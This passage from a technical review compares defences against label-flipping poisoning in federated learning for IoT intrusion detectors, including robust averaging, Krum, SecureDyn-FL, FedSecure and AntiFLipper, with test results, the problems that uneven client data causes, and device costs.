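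### Averages that ignore extremes

The server cannot pool most neural networks as it can pool trees, so it has to combine their parameters. If five clients propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −4.0 to the same parameter, the plain average is −0.04, because the one negative change outweighs the other four combined. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, which here is 0.9. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.9.

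Krum compares whole updates. With $n$ clients, of which $f$ may be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest sum. Multi-Krum averages several updates with the smallest sums.

These rules work well against an update like −4.0, but a client that flips labels seldom sends one, because it trains with the usual program for the usual number of steps. In the first step of the earlier logistic regression example, flipping every label reversed the update's direction without changing its length. A limit on update size would not block such an update, so the server has to check its direction.

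Honest clients also disagree about direction when their data differ. Suppose that 20 gateways train a detector and only four have recorded a certain scan. Those four raise the weight used to recognise it by 1, and the other 16 barely change it. The average change is about 0.2, but the median is about zero, and so is a trimmed mean that drops four values at each end. Krum will probably pick an update from one of the 16. The detector never learns the scan, although nobody has attacked it. If a malicious gateway lowers the same weight by 1, its update is no farther from the majority than those of the honest four.

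A gateway that has encountered no attacks and one that has relabelled all its attacks both train only on rows labelled "benign", so both make the model predict "benign" more often. The server can tell them apart only if it has some information about the traffic behind the labels.

### Tests with uneven IoT data

*BRFID* says that earlier work on federated IDSs did not evaluate malicious clients at all, and that tests on realistic non-IID data are still lacking. The first claim has been wrong since 2021, when Rey and colleagues flipped labels on N-BaIoT with a different device at each client. Two studies from 2026 go further by also giving the clients different mixes of classes.

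*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on 170,000 rows of N-BaIoT, 47% of them attacks, with 20 clients. In one test, half of the clients had only benign traffic and the other half only attacks. The defence uses a statistical model to group the clients' updates, then measures how far each update lies from the centre of its group, allowing for the group's normal spread. It also tracks how much that distance changes between rounds. An auditor then accepts each update, gives it less weight or rejects it. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting detectors.

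| Method | No attack | Benign flipped to attack | Attack flipped to benign | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.5% | 46.4% | 53.1% | 48.0% |
| FLTrust | 98.5% | 46.4% | 75.1% | 47.0% |
| FL-Defender | 98.0% | 46.4% | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| ShieldFL | 98.2% | 46.4% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| SecureDyn-FL | 98.4% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 96.9% |

Many of these scores come from detectors that had stopped working. A detector that always answered "attack" would score about 47% on this mix, and one that always answered "benign" would score about 53%. The published F1 scores are also consistent with this. So with benign labels flipped, four of the five existing methods produced detectors that labelled nearly everything an attack, while plain averaging lost 0.3 points. Rey and colleagues had also found that plain averaging did better than the robust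 rules against flipped labels. Here, the robust rules probably rejected the wrong clients because updates from honest clients with only one class looked so unusual, although the paper does not list which clients each method rejected.

SecureDyn-FL was the only method that scored above 95% in every column. Plain averaging scored higher when benign labels were flipped, and ShieldFL scored higher when both classes were flipped, although the paper's text presents SecureDyn-FL as the best throughout. Soomro and colleagues do not state what share of the clients was malicious in this table. They tested shares from 10% to 50% elsewhere, and attribute plain averaging's good scores to "moderate" participation by attackers.

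In a separate test with non-IID data and half of the clients malicious, accuracy on the targeted class was 1.5% without the auditor and 99.5% with it. Because neither group was a majority, the server needed another way to tell which was honest. The auditor may have learned this from labelled examples. The paper describes the auditor's training as starting with the collection of updates already labelled benign or malicious, although it says elsewhere that no labelled attacks are needed. A real operator would rarely have such labelled updates. The study also excludes colluding clients and attackers who adapt to the defence, although its abstract promises protection from "stealthy and adaptive" poisoning.

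Alkazaz (2026) tested the FedSecure defence against label flipping, backdoors and random noise on CICIoT2023 and ToN_IoT, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious and three levels of unevenness in how classes were distributed across clients. FedSecure compares each update with a central one and discards outliers using DBSCAN, a clustering method. It then gives more weight to the remaining updates that are more similar to the central one.

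According to the abstract, the detector still caught over 90% of attacks when 30% of clients were malicious and the data was very uneven. With 40% malicious clients, its F1 was 0.70, which is poor for a working IDS but higher than the 0.43 for Krum and 0.35 for FedProx, a method designed to handle uneven data but not attackers. The abstract does not name the kind of poisoning used, so these figures are not evidence about label flipping in particular.

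The weighting could make the problem of unusual clients worse. Each remaining client's weight is proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its similarity to the centre on a scale from −1 to 1 and $\beta$ is a setting. If $\beta$ were 5, a typical gateway with a similarity of 0.9 would count 33 times as much as one with 0.2. This steadies training, but the second gateway may be the only one with a medical pump. Clustering has a similar weakness, because clients that all relabel scans as benign may send similar updates while honest clients with different devices send scattered ones. The attackers could then form the densest group. FoolsGold, an older defence that Alkazaz lists, instead penalises clients for being too similar.

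### Judging a client against its own mix of classes

A server can have each client report how well the shared model predicts its labels, instead of comparing the clients' updates with each other. A client with flipped labels should report a low score, but so should an honest client whose traffic is hard to classify. *AntiFLipper* attempts to correct for this.

Suppose the shared model correctly classifies 95% of floods and 60% of scans. An honest gateway whose traffic is 80% scans and 20% floods should report an accuracy of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%, or 67%. A rule that required every client to score around 90% would exclude this gateway. AntiFLipper subtracts the expected 67% from the reported score, which leaves zero, and treats only clients whose scores are lower than expected for their own mix of traffic as suspect. The server works out the accuracy for each class from all the clients' reports,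 so it needs no data of its own. Because clients can send false reports, it also checks whether the change in each client's final layer points in roughly the same direction as the median change.

The tests used images, not IoT traffic. On CIFAR-10, with classes divided very unevenly among 20 clients, the uncorrected rule excluded an average of 18.3 clients although none was malicious, and accuracy fell to 16.3%. With the correction, the server excluded no clients. The next table gives the results with eight of the 20 clients malicious and, for comparison, with none. Each figure averages three runs.

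| Division of classes | What the attackers do | Plain averaging | AntiFLipper | Attackers found | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven | Flip all labels | 44.2% | 72.0% | All | None |
| Moderately uneven | Flip all labels and fake their reports | 44.2% | 72.0% | All | None |
| Moderately uneven | Flip half of their labels | 71.9% | 71.3% | All | None |
| Very uneven | Flip all labels | 43.8% | 49.1% | 23 of 24 | None |
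| Very uneven | Flip all labels and fake their reports | 43.8% | 43.1% | 1 of 24 | 6% |
| Very uneven | No attackers | 57.6% | 54.3% | | None |

The defence worked as intended with moderately uneven data. In the first setting, Multi-Krum missed a quarter of the attackers and excluded a third of the honest clients. When classes were evenly divided, it found every attacker and excluded only 17% of the honest clients, which supports the view that uneven data causes much of the confusion between honest clients and attackers.

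The third row shows that the number of attackers caught can be a misleading measure of success. The server caught all eight, but the model was slightly worse than if the server had left them in. Half of the excluded clients' labels were correct, and losing those harmed the model more than the false ones did.

Faked reports defeated the defence when the data were very uneven. A client fakes its report by testing the shared model on its original labels and training on the flipped ones. The direction check caught this with moderately uneven data, but with very uneven data the honest updates pointed in so many directions that the attackers' updates did not stand out. The correction for class mix, which protects honest clients with unusual data, also hid attackers with unusual data. If attackers hold most of the examples of one class, their own reports largely determine the expected score for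 that class, so a low score looks normal.

IoT networks may often resemble the very uneven case. In the earlier medical pump example, the malicious gateways held two thirds of the labels for the pump's traffic. As one remedy, the study suggests leaving a client's own report out of its expected score, but several malicious clients with the same pump could still make one another's reports look normal.

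### Informed attackers and small devices

Few of these defences have faced an attacker who was trying to get around them, and they place very different demands on the devices.

| Defence | Attacker who knew of it | Extra work for the device | What the owner or server needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Not tested | None | Comparisons between rows, and preferably trusted data |
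| Provenance | Two colluding devices, in a small simulation | Signing its data | An extra training run for each source |
| Partition aggregation | Covered by the proof, up to the certified number of flips | Running every model, if the detector is on the device | A separate model for each group |
| *BRFID* | Not tested | Running the pooled trees, if the detector is on the device | Correctly labelled traffic to test each client |
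| SecureDyn-FL | Excluded from the study | Encrypting its updates | A trusted auditor |
| FedSecure | Knowledge not specified in the threat model | None beyond ordinary training | Clustering in every round |
| AntiFLipper | Faked reports, but not imitation of honest updates | One more pass over its data | Very little |

Relabelling suits a central server better than a gateway. Comparing every pair among 100,000 flows takes about five billion distance calculations, although indexing methods can avoid many of them. Running 1,000 small models on every flow would also strain a home router, so partition aggregation would need to use far fewer models there, which would weaken its guarantee.

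SecureDyn-FL requires the most computation from its clients. They encrypt their updates so that the server cannot reconstruct private data from them. One encryption with a 2,048-bit key took 0.098 seconds on what appears to be a laptop with 64 GB of memory. At that speed, a client that encrypted 100,000 parameters one by one would need 2.7 hours per round, and the experiments ran for 50 rounds. The system prunes updates before encrypting them, and packing several values into one encryption would also reduce the time, but a cheap camera is much slower than a laptop. Soomro and colleagues acknowledge that their design is mainly for a small number of clients with sufficient computing power.

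AntiFLipper added 6.8% to local training time and 84 bytes to each upload with ten classes. On the same 20 updates, its server took 173 milliseconds per round, about the same as plain averaging, while the median took 1.6 seconds and Multi-Krum 4.1. These times come from desktop hardware, but the extra pass over the data should be a similarly small share of training on a gateway. The loss of privacy may matter more. Each client reports how many examples of each class it has, so an IDS that used these reports would reveal to the server how many attacks each home had recorded. The designers propose adding up the counts in encrypted form but have not yet implemented this.
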